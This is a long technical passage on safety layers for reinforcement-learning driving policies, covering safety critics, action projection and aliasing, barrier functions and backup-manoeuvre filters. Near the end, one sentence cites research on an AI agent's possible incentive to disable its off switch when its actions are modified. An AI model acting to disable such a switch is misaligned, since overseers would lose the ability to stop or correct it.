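On SpeedLimit, Zhang and colleagues compared K = 0, 5, 10 and 20. Without correction steps, the policy didn't reach zero cost. Five steps were enough for most decisions, so the layer usually changed each part of the action by at most 0.25. The decisions that need more steps may well be the dangerous ones, so an engineer should choose K for these rather than for the average.

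On SpeedLimit, penalty weights (κ) of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 produced similar final policies. The weight may matter more where a good starting action is harder to find, such as at a junction with obstacles on both sides.

On a desktop computer with a graphics card, USL took 2.5 milliseconds per action, five times as long as TD3 alone. The 20 correction steps took 2 milliseconds of this, or about 0.1 each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the 40 steps needed to go from full power to full braking would bring the total to 4.5 milliseconds. A car that chooses ten actions per second has 100 milliseconds for each, so even a much slower onboard computer could run the layer. But the published time is an average, so an engineer must also measure the slowest case.

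### Resampling until an action passes

The correction can be simpler when the policy chooses actions at random. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) draws several actions from the policy and discards those whose predicted risk of failure is above a threshold. It then chooses among the rest, favouring actions that are more probable under the policy. If every action is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. It also trains the policy with a safety penalty that has an adjustable multiplier, so the combination of penalty and correction is older than USL.

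Srinivasan and colleagues first train the critic where failures are harmless, such as in a simulator, and then use it while the policy learns a harder task. They reason that a critic trained on all past data may be too pessimistic, because early policies can act recklessly even after a careful action. They therefore train it on episodes in which the correction is active. The critic then estimates the risk of the corrected policy, which avoids the mismatch in USL's pseudocode. In their tests, a four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to walk faster, and about three times as often without the critic.

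Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate risk. They add a term to its loss that raises Q_c for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. Unfamiliar actions therefore get high risk estimates until the car has tried them. Across five simulated robot tasks, this reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

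Their threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and V is the recent failure rate. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and V = 0.05, an action passes only if its predicted risk is at most 0.0005. If V rises above χ, the threshold is negative and no action passes. In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw 100 actions and take the one with the lowest predicted risk among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none passes. Both rules select the same action, so the threshold has no effect if the method always draws all 100.

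Resampling uses the critic's values but not its slopes, so it can find the open lane on the right when gradient steps would end in the gap on the left. But it can find only actions that the policy is reasonably likely to draw. In the worked example, suppose the policy draws steering and throttle around (0.2, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. The nearest acceptable action is more than six standard deviations away, so 100 draws will almost certainly not include one, while USL reaches one in 13 steps.

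### One linearised step

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the linear safety layer from the cost of a single step to the cost of a whole trajectory. Its correction linearizes the limit on long-run cost around the action of the previous safe policy, which serves as a baseline, and solves the resulting problem in closed form. In the worked example, Q_c is linear, so a calculation of this kind gives the exact projection directly.

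A designer can also draw the straight line around the proposed action, but on a curved critic a single step of this kind can fall short. Suppose the throttle enters as a square:

Q_c = 0.05 + 0.1a₁ + 0.3a₂²

The proposed action (0.2, 0.8) now has a Q_c of 0.262. One linearised correction gives (0.13, 0.48), where Q_c is still 0.131. Linearising again at that point and correcting a second time lowers Q_c to 0.103. USL takes nine steps to reach (0.07, 0.35), where Q_c is 0.094, so two or three linearised steps lower Q_c nearly as much as nine USL steps. An engineer with limited computing time could use linearised steps instead, capping the size of each one to prevent large jumps where the critic is nearly flat.

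### Switching to the safest action

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate critic whose output should be positive in states from which the car can stay safe and negative in the others. The filter passes the policy's action if the critic's value for it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with the highest-valued action. Unlike USL, it does not look for a replacement close to the policy's action.

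Their critic learns from a reward that gives each safe step up to 1 point, depending on the distance from the unsafe region, and subtracts 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) points for entering that region at step t. The penalty grows with t to cancel the effect of discounting. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a crash is inevitable after 100 steps. After discounting, the car can earn up to 63 points before the crash, and a fixed penalty of 100 would subtract only 37. The total could then be positive, so the critic could rate this state as safe. The growing penalty still subtracts the full 100 after discounting, which makes the total negative.

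In theory, the right threshold is therefore zero, but when Sue and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle, they found by search that 67.38 worked best. No test episode was unsafe at this setting, compared with 98 per cent without the filter, but the average return fell from 46 to 7. A controller with a Lagrangian penalty was equally safe and had an average return of 3. On a real robotic limb made of silicone, the threshold had to be 90, because the simulator used for training predicted the limb's angles with a typical error of 15 degrees. Sue and colleagues warn that the filter can leave a robot deadlocked when safety and the task conflict.

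### When the safety critic is wrong

The gap between a threshold of 0 in theory and 90 on hardware shows roughly how much margin an inaccurate critic can require. USL has little room for such a margin, because its limit of 0.1 is already close to zero.

Suppose an action has a true Q_c of 0.6 but the critic outputs 0.05. EPO's penalty is then zero, resampling accepts the action, and neither USL's layer nor a limit linearised around the action changes it. USL's penalty and correction are therefore not independent safeguards. The correction can catch a mistake by the policy, but neither catches an underestimate by the critic. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the failure of their TRPO version of USL.

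Searching for an acceptable action makes the car more likely to carry out one whose Q_c the critic underestimates. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a true Q_c of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.075, which satisfies the limit even though every candidate's true value exceeds it.

Gradient steps are also sensitive to errors in the critic's slope, and these errors can be large even when the critic's values are accurate. Suppose the network's output has a ripple of ±0.01 that repeats every 0.1 along the throttle axis. The ripple hardly changes the values, but its slope reaches 0.63, about twice the true slope of 0.3 in the worked example, so at some throttle settings USL would increase the throttle when it should reduce it.

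The theoretical guarantees depend on the critic too. Srinivasan and colleagues assume an exact critic and earlier training data that covers every situation in the new task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow for errors, and prove that with high probability the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2h) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much an action changes risk. The last term accounts for the policy's change during an update, where h limits the KL divergence and ε_C is the largest average change in risk in any state. If the critic underestimates by 0.01 on average and γ is 0.99, the third term adds 1 to the bound, making it too loose to limit a probability. Even with a perfect critic and h = 0.01, the last term is below 1 only if ε_C is below about 0.0007.

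An engineer can identify which part of the system failed by recording Q_c before and after each correction. If Q_c stayed below δ in the seconds before a collision, the critic underestimated the danger, and more correction steps won't help. Lowering δ may not help either if the estimates were close to zero. The remedies are more training data from similar situations, better sensor input or a more pessimistic critic, such as one trained with the loss of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

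If Q_c was still above δ after all K steps, the critic detected the danger but the layer found no acceptable action. The engineer can then evaluate the critic on a grid of steering and throttle values for the recorded state. If some action on the grid meets the limit, the layer ran out of steps or ended in the wrong local minimum. If none does, the car was already in a state with no acceptable action by the critic's estimate, and the engineer should look for the mistake earlier in the trip.

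An engineer can also measure the critic's accuracy without waiting for a particular kind of crash. The engineer groups test steps by their predicted Q_c and compares each group's average prediction with the average discounted cost that actually followed. With USL's published pseudocode, the actual cost should be somewhat lower than the prediction, because the critic ignores future corrections. If the actual cost is higher, that is a clear sign that the critic underestimates danger.

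## Learning while actions are being corrected

When a safety layer changes an action, the reward that follows results from an action the policy didn't choose. If the policy proposes full throttle and the layer reduces it to gentle acceleration, the training algorithm can treat the layer as part of the environment, like the engine, and attribute the outcome to the full-throttle proposal. Or it can treat the layer as the last stage of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the corrected one.

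### Two places for the correction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) defines both options for a layer Φ that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. An action counts as safe if some policy can keep the car within its limits at every later step. Here μ is the proposed action and a* = Φ(s, μ) is the corrected one.

In safe environment RL, the learning algorithm knows nothing about Φ. The critic estimates Q(s, μ), the return after proposing μ, and a deterministic actor such as TD3's follows the usual gradient:

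∇_θ J = E[∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_μ Q(s, μ)]

In safe policy RL, the critic estimates Q(s, a*), the return after carrying out a*, and the gradient has an extra factor:

∇_θ J = E[∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_μ Φ(s, μ) · ∇_{a*} Q(s, a*)]

The extra factor is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each component of the corrected action changes per unit change in each component of the proposed action. The Bellman target must also use the corrected next action, because this critic has not been trained on unsafe actions.

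Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same optimal value function, so the best achievable return from any state is the same. A given policy followed by the layer produces the same trips whether the designer counts the layer as part of the policy or the environment, so it has the same value in both versions. The best policy in safe policy RL cannot outperform the best one in the safe environment, because a policy in the safe environment could propose the same safe actions, which the layer would pass unchanged, and earn the same return.

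The proof assumes that every state has at least one safe action, which excludes the car 10 metres from the lorry. It also assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two safe actions is also safe. This second assumption fails when a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right but cannot drive straight on. Designers usually work with a convex subset of the safe actions, and if that subset leaves out the better side, neither version can choose it.

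*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a related result, that a policy trained in a filtered environment without any knowledge of the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the constraints. Both results describe the best possible policy, which a neural network trained by gradient steps may never find.

### Action aliasing and the missing gradient

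Projection makes learning harder because it maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, a problem Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the earlier example of a car 6 metres behind another, the linear layer turns both (0, 1.0), which is full throttle straight ahead, and (−0.04, 0.80) into (−0.07, 0.64). The second proposal is much closer to being safe, but both earn the same reward.

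The Jacobian shows what the actor loses. When one linear limit is active, the layer's closed form is

a* = μ − g(gᵀμ + c̄ − C)/(gᵀg)

Only μ depends on the policy's weights, and g(gᵀμ) equals (ggᵀ)μ, so differentiating with respect to μ gives

∇_μ Φ = I − ggᵀ/(gᵀg)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by g gives g − g(gᵀg)/(gᵀg) = 0. Any part of the gradient that points along g, at right angles to the limit, therefore disappears. A direction v that runs along the limit has gᵀv = 0 and passes through unchanged.

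In the example, g = (0.3, 1.6), for steering and throttle, and the Jacobian has the rows (0.966, −0.181) and (−0.181, 0.034). Suppose the critic's gradient at the corrected action is (0, −1), so less throttle would raise the return and steering makes no difference. After multiplication by the Jacobian, the actor receives (0.18, −0.03). The throttle component has almost vanished, and the larger component now pushes the actor to steer right. In this state the actor can only move the corrected action along the boundary of the safe set, although the best action lies inside it.

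If the policy controls only the throttle, the Jacobian is 1 − g²/g² = 0 and the actor receives no gradient. The gradient also vanishes for a car with steering and throttle when two different limits are active at once, because the corrected action is then fixed at the corner where they meet. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that projection onto the type of convex set they use loses the gradient in at least one direction for every unsafe action. They warn that training can stay stuck indefinitely. Updates from other states may still get the policy unstuck, since all states share the network's weights.

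The critic in safe environment RL lacks the same information, even though this approach has no Jacobian. Aliased proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so their true Q-values are equal. A perfect critic would therefore be flat beyond the limit, with zero gradient along g. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

A learned critic's errors can help. A smooth network that has seen the return rise across safe actions on one side of the limit may continue some of that slope onto the other side. In safe policy RL, the projection's Jacobian removes that direction from the gradient exactly, however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in safe policy RL.

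One experiment illustrates the problem with a single state of a simulated quadrotor, in which the best action is safe. It used a critic trained on random actions and updated an action 50 times to increase the critic's estimate of its value. Without a safety layer, the action reached the optimum. With the layer treated as part of the environment, the action settled outside the safe set, and even its corrected version missed the optimum. With the layer treated as part of the policy, the action made no progress in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

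For some algorithms, the choice between the two versions makes no difference. A2C, an on-policy method that samples its actions from a probability distribution, has a critic that estimates the value of states, not of actions. It makes a proposal more probable if the trip went better than the critic expected. Neither the trip's outcome nor the critic's estimate depends on how the designer classifies the layer, so every update is identical, as Markgraf and colleagues prove. Aliasing still affects A2C because full throttle and 80 per cent throttle get the same credit when the layer turns both into the same action.

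### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy in safe environment RL is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction:

h = w‖μ − a*‖²

With w = 1, the penalty in the example is 0.14 for full throttle and 0.03 for the proposal (−0.04, 0.80), so the critic can learn different values for them. The critic's estimates also include future penalties, which discourages the policy from entering situations where the layer will have to intervene often.

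In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the corrected actions itself. But exploration noise keeps pushing proposed actions over the limit, so a large penalty can make the policy stay further from the limit than necessary.

In safe policy RL, a reward penalty can't fix the Jacobian, so the remedy is to add w‖μ − a*‖² to the actor's loss. With w = 0.5, this term contributes (−0.07, −0.36) to the update in the example, bringing the total to (0.11, −0.40), which reduces the throttle. But the term shrinks to zero as the proposed action approaches the edge of the safe set, so by itself it can bring the action to the edge but not inside. It also doesn't account for corrections at later steps.

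Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to overcome both problems. This is an extra network, Q_pen(s, μ), that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties. Its training target is

w‖μ − a*‖² + γQ_pen(s′, μ′)

where μ′ is the next proposal. The actor's update raises Q at the corrected action and lowers Q_pen at the proposed one. Since Q_pen takes the uncorrected proposal as input, its gradient doesn't pass through the layer's Jacobian. It can also draw the policy into the interior of the safe set if actions there lead to fewer corrections later.

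### Which version won

Markgraf and colleagues tested the variants with TD3 and A2C on four tasks. A pendulum had to stay upright, a quadrotor had to hold its position, and a point robot had to find a short path to a goal with an obstacle always in the way. In the fourth task, the agent had to run a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. They trained each variant seven times. The table gives the average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For variants with a remedy, it shows the results for the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

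| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, safe environment RL, which counts the layer as part of the environment, was clearly better than safe policy RL on every task except the pendulum. Several runs of safe policy RL never converged. Both remedies improved safe policy RL on all four tasks. According to the paper's significance tests, at least one of them always matched or beat safe environment RL with a penalty.

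The penalty critic did better where good performance and safety mostly coincide, as in balancing. The added loss did better in the navigation task, where the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe set and moving inside it has no advantage. Of the four tasks, navigation most resembles driving in dense traffic, though its obstacles don't move.

The returns do not show how much each policy relies on the safety layer, which matters if the layer might fail. With the weight at 2, the quadrotor policy trained with the added loss still needed about 193 corrections per test episode, while the one trained with a reward penalty needed 46. On the energy task, a reward penalty with a weight of 1 or 2 eliminated corrections, but the return fell to between −21 and −23. A policy that scores well with the layer in place may therefore drive poorly without it. The designer should record the number and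 size of corrections as well as the return, and test the policy in simulation with the layer switched off.

The penalty weight also needs careful tuning. On the pendulum, raising it from 0.1 to 2 reduced the return of safe environment RL from −13 to −45. For A2C on the navigation task, adding a penalty with weight 1 increased corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and reduced the return from −19 to −50. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulties on this task to how hard it is to weigh safety against performance. Plain A2C had the best average return of any variant on the navigation task, but on the pendulum its return was −177, and the added loss raised it to −7.

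Some of the energy results are doubtful because the added-loss figures for TD3 and A2C match to the last digit at all four weights, so one set is probably a copying error. The ranking on the other tasks doesn't depend on the energy results.

In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, safe policy RL took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train as safe environment RL because they used a general solver to differentiate through the projection. A linear layer with one limit can use the Jacobian derived above, which adds little training time, so a driving project with such a layer and TD3 can easily try safe policy RL with the added loss. With a more complicated layer, it makes sense to start with safe environment RL and a small reward penalty.

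### Which action to store

An off-policy algorithm must also account for which action each replay buffer record contains. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the options as the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the corrected action, or two records for each correction. Safe environment RL needs the proposed action, and safe policy RL needs the corrected one. Storing one and training as if it were the other causes problems.

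If an agent stores corrected actions but evaluates its reward critic on uncorrected proposals, as USL does, the critic has no data on actions that the safety layer always replaces. USL's safety critic has the same gap. If the reward critic overestimates the value of one of these actions, the actor moves towards it and no new data corrects the error. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a similar problem in safety critics, which are trained on a cautious policy's actions but at deployment must evaluate task-directed actions that were rare or absent in their training data.

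The opposite mistake, storing proposed actions in the buffer, is more dangerous for a layer that uses a safety critic. The buffer will then contain many records of full throttle near a lorry without a collision, because the layer intervened. Q_c learns that full throttle is safe there, and the layer stops correcting it. The car crashes, Q_c rises again, and the cycle can repeat. A safety critic that controls the layer must therefore learn from the actions the car carried out.

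Records of proposed actions also go out of date if the safety layer changes during training, as the learned linear layer in SafeRL-Kit does. If an old record shows full throttle followed by a smooth ride, that outcome depended on how the earlier layer corrected the action, and the current layer may correct it differently. Records of corrected actions stay valid because the car still responds to those actions in the same way.

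On-policy algorithms such as PPO and A2C need the proposed action because their updates use the probability with which the policy chose it. Projection maps many proposals to the edge of the safe set, where the corrected action has no ordinary probability density. SAC also uses action probabilities. When Walter and colleagues placed a projection after SAC without giving the algorithm any information about the correction, its average return on a pendulum task fell from −14 to −1,083. They attribute the drop to SAC's dependence on action probabilities but didn't test this explanation separately. PPO improved from −596 to −10 on the same task, probably because the projection kept its exploration near the upright position.

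The safest choice is to store both the proposed action and the executed one, which for a car adds only two numbers per step. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with SAC. It trains the critic on the executed action, passes the next action through the filter before computing the target, and penalises the actor for proposals that the filter would change.

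When corrections succeed, dangerous records become rare in the buffer. A safety critic trained mostly on recent safe driving can then forget what led to earlier crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps safe and unsafe records in separate buffers so that training can still use both.

The learning rule can also determine whether a policy takes future corrections into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) finds that Q-learning optimises as if its actions will never be modified, whereas an algorithm that maximises the reward it actually receives accounts for modifications. Ignoring modifications can be useful, because the system then has no incentive to disable its off switch. But a car that ignores them may plan to overtake even when its safety layer will interrupt the manoeuvre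 halfway.

### Replacing the projection with a second policy

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, replace the projection with a neural network. In their method, SEditor, one policy proposes an action μ to maximise reward. A second policy, the safety editor, receives the state and the proposal and outputs a change Δa. The car carries out

a = clip(μ + 2Δa)

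where the clipping keeps each part of the action within its range. The factor of 2 allows the editor to reverse a proposal completely, for example from full throttle to full braking.

The first policy learns to maximise Q(s, a), with the gradient passing through the editor, so this is a form of safe policy RL. The editor learns to minimise

max(0, Q(s, μ) − Q(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a)

The first term is the return lost through the edit, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Projection instead minimises the distance between the original and edited actions, but a small change in steering can reduce progress more than a large change in throttle.

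SEditor has no fixed rule that maps a whole line of proposed actions to the same action, so the Jacobian doesn't have to lose rank. But if the editor learns to imitate a projection closely, its output will barely change along the lines that the projection maps to a single action. A network also can't guarantee that the edited action is safe.

Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 navigation tasks and two car-racing tasks, with a target of one violation per 2,000 steps. They scored each method by its return relative to unconstrained SAC, multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when violations exceed the target. SEditor averaged 1.10, compared with 0.67 for SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and a policy network twice the usual size. SEditor was the only method to meet the violation target in racing. On the track with obstacles, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.08 for the Lagrangian method.

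Basing the loss on return made little difference in navigation, but in racing with obstacles, SEditor learned almost nothing when Yu and colleagues based the loss on distance instead. An editor that overwrote the proposed action, rather than adding to it, did worse in navigation, presumably because it had to learn to copy proposals that were already safe.

The violation rate still oscillated around the target in some runs, and the target itself is far too lax for a road.

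### Corrections in a differentiable simulator

Some simulators can calculate how the reward would change if the action changed slightly. Training can then backpropagate this gradient through the simulated physics to the policy, instead of estimating it from many trials. The gradient must also pass through the safety layer, so the Jacobian problem applies here too.

Walter and colleagues compared projection with a ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance from the centre. Suppose throttle runs from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −1 to 0.2, with its centre at −0.4. The mask turns a throttle of 1 into 0.2 and a throttle of 0.5 into −0.01. Different proposals stay different, and the gradient keeps 43 per cent of its strength. But the mask also changes safe actions, turning 0.1 into −0.19. A hyperbolic version uses a curve that changes safe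 actions less, turning 0.1 into 0.02.

They trained policies with SHAC, which uses simulator gradients over short stretches and a critic for the rest. On a quadrotor task, the average return was −157 without a layer, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding the squared correction to the loss raised projection's return to match training without a layer. The hyperbolic mask with the same added loss did best, and all ten of its runs converged. On the pendulum, whose action is a single number, two of ten runs got stuck with plain projection and one got stuck with the added loss.

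Walter and colleagues also tried replacing the mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix, so that the gradient passes through at full strength. This works if the action with the highest reward is safe. If it is unsafe, training converges to the point where the line from the centre to that action crosses the limit, which is generally not the best safe action.

The method was weaker on a noisy energy-management task. SHAC's return improved from −114,164 without a safety layer to −8,793 with the ray mask, but PPO reached −2,739 without any layer. Projection made training four to five times slower, and the ray mask made it seven to ten times slower. Gradients from simulators can be misleading where motion changes abruptly, as in a collision.

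## Computing safe actions from a vehicle model

A safety critic can be wrong, and a car that learns safety without a model may break its safety limits while learning, as Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. Guaranteeing safety requires a control-invariant set, a set of safe states in which the car always has an action that keeps it inside the set. The collision-free states don't form such a set, because they include states where the car can no longer avoid a collision, such as the one 10 metres from the lorry. Proving that a set is control-invariant requires a model of the car and the traffic around it.

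### The safe gap behind another car

*SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) starts from a rule in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. If the vehicle in front, the leader, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, the car behind must be able to react and stop without hitting it.

Let g be the gap, v_E and v_L the speeds of the car and the leader, and d_E and d_L their hardest braking. The reaction time r is one time step, and v′ is the car's speed at the end of that step. The leader needs v_L²/2d_L metres to stop. The car covers r(v_E + v′)/2 metres before it starts to brake, and v′²/2d_E while braking. To stop at least ε metres behind the leader, it needs

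g ≥ r(v_E + v′)/2 + v′²/2d_E − v_L²/2d_L + ε

Solving this quadratic for v′ gives the highest safe speed after the next step:

v_safe = −rd_E/2 + √[(rd_E/2)² + 2d_E(g − ε + v_L²/2d_L − rv_E/2)]

The largest admissible acceleration is then (v_safe − v_E)/r.

Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s and the leader at 25 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², r is 0.1 seconds and ε is 2 metres. To hold its speed for another step, the car needs a gap of 3 + 56.3 − 39.1 + 2 = 22.2 metres.

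| Gap | Largest admissible acceleration |
|---|---|
| 25 m | 7.3 m/s² |
| 23 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 22.2 m | 0 |
| 20 m | −5.8 m/s² |
| 19.2 m | −8.0 m/s² (full braking) |

Below 19.2 metres, the car can't brake hard enough. This boundary is where the margin

h = g − ε − v_E²/2d_E + v_L²/2d_L

equals zero, and the states with h ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set. When the car brakes fully, v_E²/2d_E falls by exactly the distance the car covers. However the leader brakes, v_L²/2d_L falls by no more than the distance the leader covers. The margin h therefore can't shrink while the car brakes fully.

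Shi and colleagues also assume that the car brakes no harder than the leader. This assumption is necessary because the formula compares only the vehicles' stopping positions. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and a lorry ahead only at 3 m/s², with speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, the formula gives a required gap of −5.4 metres, but the car would gain about 12 metres on the lorry before slowing to the lorry's speed. A designer can satisfy the assumption by entering a lower braking value for the car than it really has.

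The next table shows what happens if the car starts with the 22.2-metre gap, which should leave 2 metres at standstill, but one of the other assumptions is false.

| What is different | Distance missing |
|---|---|
| The leader's true speed is 24 m/s, not 25 | 1.1 m |
| The road is wet and both vehicles brake at 6 m/s² | 3.7 m |
| The leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 5.8 m |
| The car takes 0.5 seconds to react | 10 m |
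| The leader hits something and stops dead | 37 m |

Every row describes a collision. A third car that cuts in 10 metres ahead at the leader's speed also puts the following car outside the safe set, even if all the assumed braking limits are correct.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h that is at least 0 throughout a safe set, and for which the car always has an action that satisfies

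h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h is at least 0 now, it is still at least 0 after the step. The value of η limits how fast the car may use up its margin.

The margin from the car-following example can serve as h. If the model assumes that the leader is braking fully, each step the car drives at constant speed reduces the margin by 3 metres. With η = 1 the car may use up its whole margin in one step, which gives the 22.2-metre gap again. With η = 0.1 it may use only a tenth of its margin per step, so to hold its speed it needs a margin of 30 metres and a gap of 49.2 metres. At a gap of 30 metres it would have to brake at 5.1 m/s². A small η lets the car approach the limit more smoothly but requires a much larger gap.

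Cheng and colleagues use barrier functions in RL-CBF, a method that keeps a car within its limits while it learns. They describe the motion as

s′ = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

where f and g come from a rough model that the engineers already have, and d is the part that the model gets wrong. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty, learns d from recorded steps. Its output in each state is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.

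At every step, the policy proposes an action u, and a quadratic program finds the smallest correction a. RL-CBF uses barriers of the form h = pᵀs + q, so the program is

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε

subject to pᵀ[f + g(u + a) + μ] − k|p|ᵀσ + q ≥ (1 − η)h − ε

with u + a inside the actuator limits. The term k|p|ᵀσ makes the car keep a larger margin where the model is uncertain, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Here ε is not a distance but a shortfall with a very high price K, for example 10¹², like the one that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues added to the linear safety layer.

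If the shortfall ε is 0 throughout the safe set, the car stays inside the set with the probability given by the uncertainty bounds. If ε can be positive but never exceeds ε_max in the larger set where h ≥ −ε_max/η, the car stays in that larger set. With ε_max = 0.5 metres and η = 0.1, h could fall to 5 metres below zero. This drop exceeds the standing distance of 2 metres, so the larger set includes collisions.

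In simulated car following, RL-CBF had no safety violations during training, whereas collisions occurred in almost all trials without the barrier. However, its guarantee has gaps that matter on a road. Cheng and colleagues give k = 2 as an example, for 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level applies to a single prediction, and a trip consists of hundreds, so a guarantee for the whole trip needs wider bounds. The unknown part d also depends only on the state, so the model can't properly represent weak brakes, which change the effect of the action. The safe-gap margin contains squared speeds, so a designer would have to replace it with cautious linear approximations.

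Engineers can also learn h from data. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned barrier for a simulated wheeled robot classified all unsafe states correctly and was only mildly conservative. This accuracy doesn't guarantee that the robot has an action satisfying the barrier condition in every state, which the paper treats as a separate question.

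Barriers can also conflict with the driving task. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) simulates five cars in a row, where the fourth must stay 9 to 10 metres behind the third without being hit by the fifth. When the fourth car can't do both, another controller replaces the learned one until it has moved away from the fifth.

### Computing the whole safe set in advance

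For two cars in one lane, a few lines of algebra give the safe set. For other situations, a program can compute it on a grid of states. The program marks every collision state, then marks every state from which the other road users can force the car into a marked state whatever it does, repeating this second step until it finds no new ones. The unmarked states form the largest robust control-invariant set, which is the largest set the car can stay inside despite any behaviour the model allows. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation.

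Which actions count as safe depends on how the model allows other road users to move. If an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line at any moment, hardly any state on a country road is safe. If the model excludes such swerves, the safety guarantee holds only as long as no driver makes one.

The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A 201 × 121 × 201 grid for a vehicle with three variables has 4.9 million points. Ten variables with 100 values each give 10²⁰ points. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* that graphics processors don't remove this growth.

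A predictive safety filter needs only a small precomputed set of states. At each step, it plans a short sequence of actions that respects all limits and ends in that set, keeping the first action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The car carries out the first action, and the filter plans again. The set must be control-invariant, because otherwise the plan could end with the car 10 metres from a lorry and unable to stop in time.

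### Checking a backup manoeuvre while driving

A car can also keep a backup manoeuvre ready, such as full braking in its lane, and check at every step that the manoeuvre would still work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this.

In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup. If the simulated car stays safe and ends in a state that it can hold indefinitely, such as standing still, the real car follows the policy for that step. Otherwise, it carries out the backup, which the previous check showed to work from the present state. In the car-following example, with the leader braking fully, the check requires the same 22.2 metres as the formula. It also works on curved roads and with detailed vehicle models, which have no such formula.

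The drawback is that the filter checks the backup rather than what the policy is about to do. Suppose the car is 57 metres from the stationary lorry at 30 m/s and has begun a lane change that will take 1.5 seconds. One more step followed by braking would end in a collision, so the filter makes the car brake. The lane change would have been safe, though, because it takes only 45 metres.

A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by searching for the latest safe moment to switch. It would simulate the complete lane change followed by braking in the new lane, find that this works, and let the car continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the policy's action wherever model predictive shielding does. However, gatekeeper has to simulate more trajectories, although it can do so in parallel, and predict other traffic further ahead.

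Backup control barrier functions correct the action gradually instead of switching to the backup controller. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state and calculates how a small change in the present action would shift each point of that trajectory. This gives a set of linear constraints on the action, and a quadratic program finds the action closest to the original that satisfies them.

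All three methods assume that the simulated car moves like the real one and that the prediction covers whatever other road users might do during the manoeuvre. If a pedestrian steps out after the check, the car may hit them while following the stored manoeuvre. Standing still is a safe end state only if the drivers behind can stop.

### Driving with the safe gap built in

SECRM-2D, the driving system of Shi and colleagues, applies the safe-gap formula to every acceleration. The policy network outputs a number between −3 and 3, which the system rescales to the range from full braking to the largest admissible acceleration. Rescaling avoids the action aliasing of a projection because different outputs produce different accelerations. The policy also chooses whether to change lanes, but the system blocks the change unless it would leave a safe gap between the car and its new leader and between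 the new follower and the car.

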